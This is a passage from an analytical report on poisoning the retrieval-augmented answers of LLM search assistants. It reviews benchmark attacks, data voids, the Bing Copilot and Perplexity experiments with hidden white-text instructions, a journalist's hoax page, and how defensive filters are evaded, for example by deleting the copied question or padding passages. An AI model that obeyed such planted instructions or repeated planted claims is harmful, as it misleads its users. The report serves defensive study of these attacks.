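| ASR with an agent that writes its own queries | 72% | 58% | 52% |

Rephrasing the question lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 6–12 points. On NQ and MS MARCO, much of the drop occurred because the retriever put fewer planted passages in the context. On HotpotQA, planted passages still filled every slot, but the ASR fell by six points. The model may have been less likely to follow a passage whose opening question no longer matched the one the model had to answer.

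The agent reduced the attack's success much more, and the biggest drop, 41 points, was on HotpotQA, the easiest dataset to attack in the ordinary setup. HotpotQA questions combine facts from different articles. The planted passages match the whole question, but an agent can look up each fact separately and never send a query that resembles it. Zou and colleagues report no retrieval score for the agent, so some of the drop may also come from the extra clean text that repeated searches retrieve.

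A commercial assistant almost never searches for the user's exact words. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, extracted the search queries from the data that ChatGPT streams to the browser. They used 80 real user questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and asked most of them 20 times in each of several model settings between March and July 2026.

| ChatGPT setting | Queries per answer | Answers with the user's exact question as a query | Pages returned | Pages cited |
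|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 5.5% | 39 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 0% | 19 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 0% | 74 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 0% | 23 | 6.5 |

The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rows cover only about 30 questions each, because OpenAI withdrew those settings before the researchers had finished. Query rewriting can also change the language of a question. With GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, about two-thirds of the answers to Chinese questions relied only on English queries, so a planted page in Chinese would have had to rank for an English search.

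GPT-5.4 Thinking often searched in several rounds. In the first round, 25% of its queries used an operator that restricts results to a particular site, and in later rounds 55% did. This restriction excludes planted pages on every other site, whatever text they contain.

Assistants also split one request into different searches. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that responds to a request for a new mascara by searching both for what to look for in a mascara and for the best mascaras. A page that promotes one product may match the second search but not the first.

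Running several queries also gives a planted page more chances to be retrieved. If a page had a 10% chance of appearing in the results for each of 12 queries, and the chances were independent, it would appear at least once in 72% of runs. The queries all come from the same question, so the real figure would be lower. The page would also share the context with many more results. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) cites an evaluation by Medrano and colleagues in which combining several queries found more relevant documents, but reranking and limits on context length, which also apply to planted pages, could cancel the gain.

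Some evidence suggests that poisoning attacks can survive rewording of the question. *InceptionRAG* (2026) plants two linked documents per question in benchmark corpora. These documents were still retrieved reliably when the researchers rewrote each question in five ways. Zou and colleagues likewise found modest retrieval losses in their paraphrase test. Neither test included queries on a different subject, in another language or restricted to certain sites.

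### When the planted page is certain to appear

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how often search agents endorse a product or service that manipulated web pages promote. They wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and gave the attacker an invented brand to promote in each case. Thirteen models answered the questions, with no limit on the number of searches. Software between the models and the search engine returned stored Google results, ten at a time, with either the top result or the top three replaced by manipulated ones. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the brand.

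Each model faced 264 attacks across six kinds of manipulation. The attack success rate averaged 13.4%, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. No model recommended an invented brand when the results were clean.

| Manipulation | Results replaced | Average ASR | Highest ASR for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model, hidden in the page's code | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
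| False evidence, hidden in the page's code | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| The claim in the snippet but not on the page | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| A page that poses as an expert or institutional source | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three unconnected pages that agree | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The earlier point about previews needs qualifying, because the search software usually returned the page's text along with the snippet, and a false claim that appeared only in the snippet rarely worked.

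Chen and colleagues also varied the number of manipulated results for Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model. The attack success rate was 39% with one manipulated page, 55% with two different pages that agreed, and 77% with three. Showing the same institutional page two or three times made almost no difference. Schuster and colleagues had found that a repeated table did sway models, but they used open-weight models and a forced choice between two answers. Placing the three pages at the top, middle or bottom of the list had no clear effect, though with 44 questions only a large difference would have shown up.

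All these figures measure how often the attack succeeds once the manipulated pages are in the search results, which Chen and colleagues assume the attacker has already achieved. Their software answered each agent's first search with the stored results for the attacked query, whatever the agent had typed. Follow-up searches on clearly different subjects went to live Google and returned only clean pages. The study therefore doesn't measure how often an agent would encounter the manipulated pages. If they appeared in only one run out of ten, Gemini 3 Flash's 31.4% would fall to about 3%.

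The assumption that poisoned pages will rank matters most for the strongest attacks, which need three pages in the same list of results. If each page independently had a 30% chance of appearing, all three would appear in fewer than 3% of searches. Chen and colleagues argue that attacks with several agreeing pages take little effort because an attacker can easily publish more of them. But getting a page to rank is usually hard, and their experiment leaves ranking out.

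The setup could also affect the rates, because GPT-5.4-mini wrote the manipulated pages, judged the answers and was one of the models under test. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the pages and check a sample of the judgments. The rewritten pages changed at most one result for GPT-5.4-mini, and the two judges agreed on the whole sample.

GPT-5.4-mini's low ASR may reflect its training. It averaged only 1.4 searches per question, and Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT models rely more on their training than on search results. In a smaller test, users asked for an add-on "skill" that would let an AI agent do a job such as payroll or travel booking. Three planted sources recommended a skill that didn't exist, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in 17 of 18 cases. A model that resists false claims about well-known products may have nothing to check an unfamiliar name against.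 Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted the fake skill, but in eight of ten cases without an attack, it denied that OpenClaw, a real agent program, or a suitable skill for it existed.

Searching again can correct a false answer, but not for every model. Pagadala and colleagues gave four models text containing the correct answer after the assistant had confidently stated a wrong one earlier in the conversation. Nemotron's accuracy was 16 points lower than without the wrong answer, while the other three models lost two points at most. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron lost 33 points and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, lost 13. The wrong answers in this experiment were the models' own mistakes, but a user who believed a planted claim could well insist on it too.

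### Questions with few honest pages

A *data void* is a search for which little or no reliable content exists. An attacker can look for one or create one. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, take five ways of doing this from earlier research on search engines by Golebiewski and boyd:

- publish during breaking news, before reliable reports appear
- invent a new term and get people to search for it
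- fill an old term that other writers have stopped using
- promote a different wording for a familiar subject, so that searches for it return a separate set of pages
- answer loaded questions that reputable sites don't address

Their example is Ulvexa, an invented supplement. Someone recommends it in a parents' forum, and a parent then asks an assistant whether Ulvexa is safe for children. The seller's page may be the only one with an answer. If the parent instead asked which supplements are safe for children, the same page would compete with thousands of others, many from health authorities. The attacker's extra work is getting people to use the new word, and no retrieval benchmark includes that work in the budget.

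Guerra and colleagues created 56 data voids, published one page for each and asked three commercial assistants about them. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the test conditions. The figure was 42.3% for pages on an old domain that search engines indexed automatically or on a new domain that the researchers submitted for indexing. The remaining pages were on new domains that search engines had to discover without a submission. If the three groups were equally large, these pages appeared about 8% of the time, so indexing seems to have made a big difference.

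These rates are not ASRs, because an answer counted even if it mentioned the page only to question it or merely listed the link, although that was rare. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the page came with a warning. The page appeared slightly less often when the question was sceptical, and the researchers found no evidence of large differences between the assistants.

One planted page can therefore be enough when there are no legitimate pages to compete with it, as the benchmark results on competing texts would suggest. But even on the better domains, the page was absent from more than half of the conditions, so a lack of competition doesn't guarantee that the engine returns a page or that the assistant uses it.

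Data voids can open and close quickly. Scalco, Gesualdo and colleagues (2026), in *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media*, studied COVID-19 vaccination campaigns in six European countries, using data from social media, Google, Wikipedia and online news. Misinformation made up a larger share of what circulated when reliable information was scarce. This is a correlation, and the study didn't involve AI assistants, but it suggests that an attacker's timing matters, since a page indexed two weeks after a news event may face hundreds of competitors that didn't exist on the first day.

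### Drift and the measurement of exposure

The same question can bring back different pages an hour later. The search engine adds and drops pages and adjusts its ranking, the language model words its queries differently each time, and the company that runs the assistant replaces the model every few months. An exposure figure from a single test may no longer hold the following month.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much results vary over 20 runs of the same question. With GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, 41–45% of the pages found across the runs appeared in only one run, and 8–9% appeared in 14 or more. Two runs typically had about 30% of their combined pages in common. The overlap in sites was about 40%, so the assistant often returned to the same site but found a different page. It could easily miss text on a single page of a popular site, even if the site appears regularly.

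Exposure on the web is therefore a probability, which researchers have to estimate from repeated runs. If a page never appears in $n$ independent runs, its true exposure could still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

at the 95% confidence level. For 20 runs, this is 14%, and it takes about 100 runs to bring it down to 3%. A page that appears once in 20 runs could have a true exposure anywhere from 1% to 24%. A single failed search says very little about whether an attack would work.

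Repeating one question is not enough either, because real users word their questions differently. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) uses 200 ChatGPT-written questions on each topic, in ten categories such as value for money or common complaints. The researchers kept any repeated questions, assuming that popular ones would recur among real users. They acknowledge that a model may associate a topic with certain sources, which could bias the questions it writes. Logs of real questions would be better, but companies rarely share them.

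Searching Google by hand is a poor way to find out which pages an assistant will cite. Jiang and colleagues compared the pages ChatGPT cited with five pages of Google results for the user's question and everything OpenAI's API returned for it. Together, the Google and API results included only 26–28% of the cited pages and about half of the cited sites.

A researcher can measure exposure without publishing anything false. They can pick an existing honest page that resembles what an attacker could realistically produce, on a site of similar age and reputation, and count how often the assistant retrieves it. They can also publish a harmless page about an invented word, although that measures exposure only in a data void. Either test should run on several dates and record which model answered, because in two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions ChatGPT switched models without notice, after 14 runs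 in one and 16 in the other.

Operators can see more than outsiders can. Pagadala and colleagues recommend that they log the queries, the ranked results, the pages opened, the exact text that entered the context, the reason the agent stopped and the final answer. With such a log, an operator can tell whether a test page was missing from the results, was never opened or lost the relevant passage when the system cut it. An attacker would need to respond differently to each of these failures. *From Prompt to Recommendation* similarly advises website owners that if a page already answers the question well but rarely appears, adding more content to the same site may not help. By the same reasoning, an attacker whose page is relevant but ranks too low gains little by raising N on that site.

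## Tests on deployed assistants and search engines

A test on a commercial assistant measures the combined effect of all its stages, from indexing to the final answer, including filters that the company has never described. But an outsider sees only the answer and its citations, so a failed attack gives few clues about which stage stopped it. A false page on the live web can also mislead people outside the experiment.

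The people who ran the tests below mostly avoided that harm by lying only about invented products or themselves. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) tested Microsoft's Bing Copilot search assistant and Perplexity. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested ChatGPT and Google's products and described his tests in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

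| | Camera test | GitHub test | BBC test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Bing Copilot | Perplexity with three models, Bing Copilot | ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews |
| Date | 2024 | 2024 | February 2026 |
| Manipulated pages | One or three, each for its own product | One | One |
| Question | Which of seven named cameras to buy | What a research lab does | Which technology journalists are best at eating hot dogs |
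| Trials | Not stated | 10 per Perplexity model, 5 for Copilot | Informal |
| What counted as success | The answer recommends the camera | The answer calls the altered page the best source on the lab | The answer repeats the invented ranking |
| Result | 59% with planted text, 34% without | 28 of 28 answers, when the assistant read the page | All three products repeated it |

### Invented cameras in Bing Copilot

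Nestaas and colleagues put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news stories on their own domain. Some pages contained instructions telling the language model to recommend that page's product, often in tiny white type that visitors wouldn't see. Their attack was therefore mostly prompt injection, while the PoisonedRAG passages only state a false claim.

In the camera test, the researchers asked Copilot to look up seven cameras and recommend one. Three were real models from companies such as Sony and Canon, and four were invented. The question told Copilot to look for the invented ones on the researchers' domain. This all but guaranteed that Copilot would retrieve the new pages, which ranked too low for an ordinary question to bring them up. Copilot recommended an invented camera 59.4% of the time when its page contained the planted text and 34.0% of the time when it didn't. The rate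 for the real cameras was 57.9%.

The paper presents 34.0% and 59.4% as rates before and after the attack, but they probably come from the same answers. In the appendix, the researchers trace the figures to a test in which at least one of the four invented cameras always had planted text. The 34.0% would then be the rate for an unmanipulated page competing with a manipulated one. In another test, which used only invented cameras, Copilot always recommended both of two similar cameras when neither page was manipulated, but planting text on one page lowered the other camera's rate. If this also happened in the main test, the true starting rate was above 34%, and the attack raised it by less than the near doubling that the paper reports.

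The attacker's camera was also more likely to be the only product in the answer when the planted text echoed the user's request (36% of the time, compared with 0–9% otherwise). An attacker who can't predict the user's wording would probably see rates closer to 0–9%.

Nestaas and colleagues also varied the number of manipulated pages from zero to four, with four products competing. Each page promoted its own product, so adding pages added rivals rather than increasing one attacker's poison budget. Going by the labels on their chart, a page that began attacking in Copilot gained 32 points if one rival was already attacking and 28 if two were, but lost 16 if all three were. With Claude 3 Opus in Perplexity, the fourth page to attack lost 99 points, because the model often refused to recommend anything when given several manipulated pages.

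Too much obvious manipulation can therefore backfire. Several pages that simply state the same false fact would probably look less suspicious than several that each contain an instruction to ignore the others.

### The lab's own GitHub page

A second test did not require naming the domain. The researchers' lab has an official website and a GitHub page, and both ranked in the top five results for the lab's web address. Nestaas and colleagues added a footnote to the GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the lab, then asked the assistants for information about the lab.

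Perplexity read the GitHub page in 8 of 10 runs with its default model, 7 of 10 with Claude 3 Opus and 8 of 10 with GPT-4o. It repeated the claim in all 23 of those runs. Copilot repeated the substance of the claim in all five of its runs.

For Perplexity, exposure was 77% and conditional success was 100%, although with 23 runs the true conditional success could be as low as 88%. As in the reranking tests, the attack failed only when the text did not reach the model. This happened in almost a quarter of the runs even though the page was in the top five search results, so an attack with N = 1 would have fallen short here unless exposure improved.

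The planted text also undermined an honest source, the lab's official website. GPT-4o never cited the site after reading the footnote. Claude 3 Opus cited it in five of its seven answers, but in four of those it did so to warn that the site was untrustworthy.

These rates are out of date. Nestaas and colleagues told the affected companies about the problem in March 2024. Microsoft acknowledged it and was still building protections when Nestaas and colleagues (2024) published the first version of their paper after a 90-day embargo. Microsoft had added the protections to Copilot by the 2025 version. In the 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues, hidden instructions almost never worked. The software in those tests differed from a commercial product's, but the drop is large enough to suggest that crude instructions have lost most of their effect.

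### Which pages Copilot read

Nestaas and colleagues asked Copilot about popular search terms of 2023 in five categories (news, people, films, recipes and stadiums) and looked up how Bing ranked the pages Copilot read. In half of the searches, at least one page ranked below tenth place and would not have been on Bing's first page of results. The order in which Copilot read the pages had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Bing's order, where 1 would mean the same order.

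An attacker could therefore predict fairly well what Copilot would read, and a page didn't have to rank near the top to be included. The ranking finding is weaker than it sounds, though, because it counts a search if even one page ranked low, and an assistant that reads more than ten results for a query will always read one from outside the top ten. The paper doesn't give the number of pages per search, so the result may only mean that Copilot often read more than ten results for a query. Reading more results makes it easier for an attacker's page to be included, but it also brings in more honest text.

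Jiang and colleagues found that Google's results poorly predicted which pages ChatGPT cited, so the close match with Bing's ranking doesn't hold for every assistant.

Low rank could help the attacker. In a test with invented news sites, Nestaas and colleagues planted text on one page to promote a different one. The attack worked best in Copilot when the model read the manipulated page last. Its success rate in Copilot never exceeded 25%, compared with 95–100% when a page promoted itself, although it did better in Perplexity. In 80% of the successful cases, Copilot didn't mention the page with the planted text, so users would have had no link to that page to check. Two years later, Chen and colleagues tested pages that agreed on false claims and found no clear effect of position, so position may matter more when planted text gives instructions than when it offers evidence.

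Copilot also changed during the study, so tests before and after 11 April 2024 measured different systems. Until that date, it received only about 400 characters from each of the researchers' pages, and one such page per search. Afterwards, it received thousands of characters per page and several pages at once. A passage as short as the PoisonedRAG example would have fitted easily into the old format, but in the new one it would have competed with several long documents.

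### A false page about hot dogs

Germain had received a tip that people were influencing AI answers by publishing articles on their own websites. To check, he wrote an article about the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists for his personal site, which gets little traffic. He claimed that the sport was popular in his profession and cited results from a South Dakota contest that never took place. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, the trick took about 20 minutes, and both ChatGPT and Gemini presented his hot-dog-eating prowess as fact.

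Germain's poison budget was one page on a low-authority site, and he tested it against finished products with all their filters running. He had no formal control but hardly needed one, because the assistants couldn't have learned the ranking anywhere else. The test is good evidence that a single page can pass through every stage of a commercial system.

Germain's test is poor evidence about questions that already have good, honest answers online. Gizmodo notes that Google's data on search interest in the topic is a flat line, which made the subject easy to dominate. Ranking systems can only order the pages that exist, and no newspaper or encyclopedia had written about the subject, so Germain's page filled a data void and had no such source to outrank.

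The models also had nothing to check the claim against. According to Futurism, the trick targets questions that a chatbot can't answer from its training data, so the chatbot has to search the web.

An attacker does much worse when they must compete with honest pages. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a single manipulated page had an attack success rate (ASR) of 39% against the most vulnerable model, and the page was guaranteed to be among the results. A page on a small personal site would rarely appear in the results for a question that hundreds of established sites answer.

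A reporter's success in three products may also overstate an attacker's chances in data voids, because a reporter whose page never appeared would have had less to report. The pages that Guerra and colleagues published for their voids were absent from more than half of the test conditions, even on the best-indexed domains.

### The same question after the news coverage

The publicity has probably spoiled any attempt to repeat the experiment. On 25 February 2026, an anonymous reader asked xAI's chatbot Grok the question and posted its answer as a comment on the blog post *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026). Grok answered that the article was a deliberate fake, that the championship did not exist, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews had taken about 24 hours to pick up the claim.

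By then, news stories about the hoax were online, so accurate pages were available to answer the question. This fits the idea that competing pages matter more than the number of planted ones. But the evidence is a single Grok answer copied by an unknown person, and there is no earlier Grok answer to compare it with.

Grok's answer also illustrates the scoring problem from the benchmarks. It first named Germain as the reigning, "self-proclaimed" champion and only then exposed the fake, so string matching would count it as a successful attack.

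### When the attacker supplies the question

An attacker gains little from controlling the answer to a question nobody asks, even if one page is enough to do it. But a fraudster can choose a victim and give them a reason to search. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reported that the FBI accuses an Oregon man of using manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

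These are allegations, and the case can't yield an ASR without a count of the searches that returned an accurate answer. The women presumably had other reasons to believe him. But the case suggests that obscure questions deserve more attention than their search volume implies, because an attacker who needs only a few dozen people to see one false answer about one person doesn't have to compete with major websites.

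Lily Ray, a search optimisation specialist at the firm Amsive, told the BBC that chatbots are much easier to trick than Google was two or three years ago. This is her impression and would be hard to test now, but the tests so far on data voids are consistent with it.

### Google's rules on manipulated answers

On 15 May 2026, three months after the BBC test, Google expanded its definition of search spam to include attempts to manipulate the generative AI responses in its search engine. The old definition covered attempts to trick Google into ranking content highly, as the comparison in Search Engine Land shows. Google said in its *Latest documentation updates* that it made the change to clarify that the spam policies apply to all of Google Search.

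The entry doesn't mention the BBC. Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, connects the two events but reports Google's position that the wording only clarifies rules it already enforced. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) also finds no new rules in the update. If Google is right, it was already enforcing these rules in February, and Germain's page got past that enforcement.

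Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google has to detect a planted page before it can apply either penalty, so the penalties may shorten the time the page stays in the results without stopping it from appearing at first. Removal after a month may not matter to a fraudster who needs the page for only a week. The policy has no figures for how much spam Google misses or how long detection takes, and without them nobody can calculate how the policy changes the poisoning budget an attacker needs.

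The rules probably do more against an attacker who raises N. Google's definition of spam includes producing many pages mainly to influence rankings, spreading them over several sites to hide their number, and republishing copied text with synonyms swapped in. Five reworded versions of a false article on five new sites resemble several of these patterns, while a single false article on an old blog resembles none. The ban on hidden text, such as white text on a white background, would also cover many of the pages that Nestaas and colleagues made.

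Google's policies are harder to apply to text planted on somebody else's site. Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain, which would help a planted page on a respected site. Its site reputation policy prohibits outside content that a site hosts mainly to exploit the site's ranking, but not forums and comment sections that exist for users' own posts. Planted comments like those in the WARP experiments, which used research systems, might break the general ban on manipulation, but Google would have to recognise each one as manipulative.

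Enforcement of the site reputation policy now also depends on the user's location. Under a change of 28 August 2026, Google's manual penalties for hosted content do not affect results in the European Economic Area. There, Google may instead treat the hosted section as separate from the main site and rank it on its own merits. The same planted page could rank differently in Paris and New York, so an exposure test should record the location. Nestaas and colleagues had already noticed that some of Copilot's results changed with the location of their connection.

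Google explains in its guide for website owners that its AI features draw on the core ranking systems and the ordinary search index. An AI answer can use a page only if the page is in the index and eligible to appear with a snippet. The system also generates several related queries for each question, a process Google calls *query fan-out*. Google considers it spam to write a separate page for each of these queries mainly to influence the answers.

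Source authority therefore affects AI Overviews. Germain's success doesn't contradict that, because a site with a low score can still come first if no other page answers the question. On a well-covered question, the same systems should rank a page like his lower.

According to Google's guide, collecting fake mentions of a product across the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because ranking favours good content and other systems block spam. Google offers no data to support this, and it has an interest in discouraging the practice. Its AI features also show what people write in blogs, videos and forum discussions, where a planted opinion is hard to tell from a real one, so the claim may hold only for clumsy campaigns.

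### Varying the number of pages on a real product

None of these tests measures a poison budget on a question with good honest answers. Germain planted one page, and Guerra and colleagues planted one for each of their data voids. The manipulated camera pages competed with one another. Chen and colleagues raised the number of agreeing pages from one to three, but they did so in their own software, which put the pages into the results.

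In the missing experiment, researchers would ask a commercial assistant questions that many reliable pages answer. They would record its answers with no planted page, then with one, two and more pages that support the same false answer. Each planted page would need its own site, since several pages on one site may count as little more than one. The researchers would also have to record whether the assistant retrieved each page. Otherwise, when the false answer didn't appear, they couldn't tell whether the assistant had failed to retrieve the page or had retrieved it but didn't use its claim.

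Such a test would need far more trials than the ones above. Suppose a planted page reaches the model in 20% of runs and changes the answer as intended in half of those, for an ASR of 10%. A second page with the same chances, independent of the first, would raise that to 19%. Researchers would need about 240 answers with one page and 240 with two to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. They would also have to alternate between the two conditions, because the index and the model could change while they collected the answers. Ten runs were enough for Nestaas and colleagues only because the planted text worked every time it reached the model.

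Testing questions that reliable pages already answer is also harder to justify ethically than testing questions about an imaginary camera, which nobody outside the experiment was likely to ask. On the live web, researchers would have to publish false answers where people who ask the real questions could find them. The company that runs the assistant could avoid this by adding the pages to a private copy of its index.

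An assistant that answers from a company's internal documents is easier to test in the same way. Its operator controls the whole collection, so the setting is closer to the benchmarks than to the open web. The operator can copy the index, add one to five planted passages per question, run real employee questions through the production filters and then delete the copy. Planted passages may compete with few legitimate documents, since a company often has only one document on its travel rules or on a customer's contract. One planted passage could then be half of the relevant text, and the attacker's main difficulty would be getting write access to the collection.

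## What static benchmark corpora leave out

Most published poison budgets come from tests on Natural Questions (NQ), HotpotQA and MS MARCO, public datasets that researchers made to study question answering without considering attackers. By contrast, an operator who tests a copy of the company's own index uses the documents that employees read and the questions they ask.

### Old texts on well-covered subjects

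Redfield, Epstein and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, took real queries from Google's search engine and showed each one to an annotator with a Wikipedia page from the top five results. The annotator marked the paragraph that answered the query and, where possible, a short answer within it. *ReQA* (2019) adds that each question came from more than one user. Requiring a highly ranked Wikipedia page and more than one user favours popular subjects that Wikipedia covers well, so the corpus would rarely include a data void. But it also leaves out the official sites and news reports that a planted page would have to outrank in a live search.

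In HotpotQA, from 2018, passages face even less competition for slots. Its corpus contains only the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which leaves many subjects with a single text. This probably explains why passages containing only the false claim took 99% of the slots.

MS MARCO, released in 2016, is the closest of the three to web search. *Answer Generation for Retrieval-based Question Answering Systems* (2021) describes a subset of 182,000 queries from Bing's logs, each with the ten most relevant passages and an annotator's answer. A planted passage may therefore compete with about ten legitimate ones on the same question, though some of those may not contain the answer.

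Zou and colleagues did not count the clean texts that answered each target question, but their results allow a rough estimate of how much the missing ones matter. Without an attack, the system answered 70 of the 100 NQ questions correctly. One planted passage among four clean ones succeeded on 48 questions. If those 48 included all 30 that the system already got wrong, the planted passage overturned 18 of 70 correct answers, or 26%. The same calculation gives 33% for MS MARCO and 43% for HotpotQA. These are lower bounds, but an attacker who has to displace a correct answer probably does worse than the reported rate for one passage.

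Each PoisonedRAG passage also enters the corpus as a separate entry, so no splitter cuts it and no surrounding page dilutes it. These passages have median lengths of 32–42 words. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found median text lengths of 81 words for NQ, 79 for HotpotQA and 52 for MS MARCO in subsets of the three corpora.

These corpora also never change. One of Zou and colleagues' target questions is when the Apple iPhone SE came out. The dataset's answer is 31 March 2016, but Apple released new phones under the same name in 2020 and 2022, so a live search would return several correct dates. A filter that rejects any passage with a different date would lose nothing on the benchmark but block real news in production. Attackers can exploit this, since some planted passages present the false claim as a correction. Kumar and Sahaym dropped a planned test of legitimate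 updates, so their results can't show how often filters confuse real updates with planted corrections.

### Questions with one right answer

Zou and colleagues chose closed-ended questions because they are easy to score. Their examples from NQ include who wrote the *Mission: Impossible* theme and which letter the Atlantic Ocean resembles. According to *ReQA*, only about 36% of NQ's questions have a short answer on the Wikipedia page, so this choice leaves out most of what the Google users asked. Zou and colleagues also tested 100 claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER, which still limits the model to three fixed answers, and the black-box attack success rate (ASR) was 97%.

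People also ask assistants for recommendations and comparisons. As in the WARP tests, a planted name in such an answer doesn't have to displace a correct one, so these requests should be easier to poison once the planted text has reached the model. A proper comparison with benchmark questions would need logs of real conversations, which neither Zou and colleagues nor Kumar and Sahaym had.

GPT-4 picked the wrong answers at random, such as diamond as the most stable mineral at the earth's surface (the correct answer is quartz). A real attacker would pick an answer that benefits them and that readers might believe. Some of GPT-4's planted passages were also careless. One described a "chemically-revised universe" in which the acetate ion had become the sulfate ion, but GPT-3.5 still answered correctly because the passage contained the right name. An attacker who checked each passage would avoid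 such failures. But a believable lie may be harder to write than a random one, and Zou and colleagues did not compare plausible wrong answers with absurd ones.

### Filters that detect the question

The planted passages also weaken tests of defences. Each black-box PoisonedRAG passage begins with the target question, copied word for word, so a filter can catch the attack by looking for the question without judging the claim.

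Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published tests of defences. In eight, the planted passages verifiably contained the question. Five others had a different giveaway, such as a fragment repeated up to ten times. In one of those five, the planted passages had 119–162 words and the clean ones exactly 100, so a word count separated them almost perfectly. Two tests had neither giveaway, and the other six had too few published details to tell. The TrustRAG paper describes planted passages that don't contain the question, but its released code inserts it.

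Kumar and Sahaym then deleted the copied question from the original PoisonedRAG passages for NQ and changed nothing else. The table gives the *miss rate* (the share of planted passages that a filter lets through) and the *false positive rate* (the share of clean passages that it removes).

| Filter | Miss rate with the question | Miss rate without it | False positive rate, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
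| Simple check for the question's wording | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% → 2.3% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% → 6.1% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% → 11.7% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% → 15.3% |

RAGuard compares how predictable the wording is in the two halves of a passage and measures how similar the passage is to the question. Copying the question into the passage affects both measurements, which explains why RAGuard did so much worse when the copied question was removed. RAGuard also did worse than the simple check on the original passages. RAGDefender and TrustRAG look for passages that resemble each other, and most of that resemblance remains after the question is deleted.

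Leaving the question out of poisoned passages makes the attack less successful on some datasets. In Kumar and Sahaym's corpus of 24,295 texts, the search still returned 93% of the shortened passages among its top ten. When Zou and colleagues tested the false claim alone in the full corpora, without a filter, the attack success rate (ASR) was 28 points lower on NQ and 34 points lower on MS MARCO, but no lower on HotpotQA. A simple check for the question could therefore lower the ASR of an attacker who knows about it by around 30 points on two of the three datasets. The attacker could recover some of that loss by opening the passage with text that resembles the question without copying it. A live assistant writes its own queries, so an exact copy of the user's question would help the attacker less, and a check for exact copies would catch fewer poisoned passages.

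### What happens at a fixed threshold

Many filters give each passage a suspicion score and remove those above a threshold. A common measure of these filters is AUROC, the probability that a random planted passage scores higher than a random clean one. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but which passages reach the model also depends on the threshold.

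Kumar and Sahaym trained a filter to detect planted passages and tested it on medical questions. It caught every one, but the planted passages, at about 42 words, were all shorter than the research abstracts around them. When Kumar and Sahaym padded them to normal length with shuffled words from clean texts, the filter missed 98.6% of them at its fixed threshold, and the share that reached the context rose from zero to 94%. The filter had learned to give short texts higher scores. Padding pushed the planted passages' scores below the threshold, but most still scored higher than the clean texts, so the filter's AUROC was still 0.953.

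A stricter threshold can partly fix this. When Kumar and Sahaym set it to remove 5% of the clean passages, the filter missed 32% of the planted ones. An operator can set such a threshold from clean texts alone, before any attack. No threshold helped once Kumar and Sahaym had removed both the copied question and the difference in length, because the AUROC was 0.503, about chance. However, the search returned only 18% of those passages, so most would not have reached the model anyway.

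The warning about AUROC applies to fewer papers than the title suggests, since only one of the 21 tests in the survey reported a ranking measure. More often, the tests omitted the false positive rate at the threshold in use, as 12 of the 21 did. That rate matters because a filter can reach a miss rate near zero by removing almost everything. On financial questions, TrustRAG's clustering stage missed only 0.9% of the planted passages but removed 66.5% of the clean ones.

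Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released TrustRAG and RAGDefender code on the ordinary five-slot context. TrustRAG removed 99% of the planted passages but left no passages at all for 84 of 100 questions. A low ASR in that setting shows that the model didn't repeat the planted claim, but for most questions it had no retrieved text to use. RAGDefender left an average of 1.4 planted passages per question, in a context that had almost no clean text before filtering. This fits the high ASRs that *Divide and Doubt* measured for RAGDefender in the same setting.

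The paper was still under review in October 2026, and its experiments are small. The runs of the released code used 100 questions. The other filter results used 40 questions each, one retriever and no reranker, and their NQ subset is about 110 times smaller than the full corpus. Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own versions of all seven published defences and ran the released code of only two. Outside NQ, they generated the planted passages from templates, which may be easier to detect than natural text. The NQ comparison is the most reliable, because its passages came from the original attack and the two versions differ only in the copied question.

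### Gaps that make the threat look larger

For four of the gaps between benchmarks and production, researchers have measured an effect that lowers the ASR.

| Benchmark condition | Effect of a more realistic condition on the ASR | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the exact question | Falls by 6–12 points with rephrased questions, by 25–41 points with an agent that writes its own queries | Zou and colleagues |
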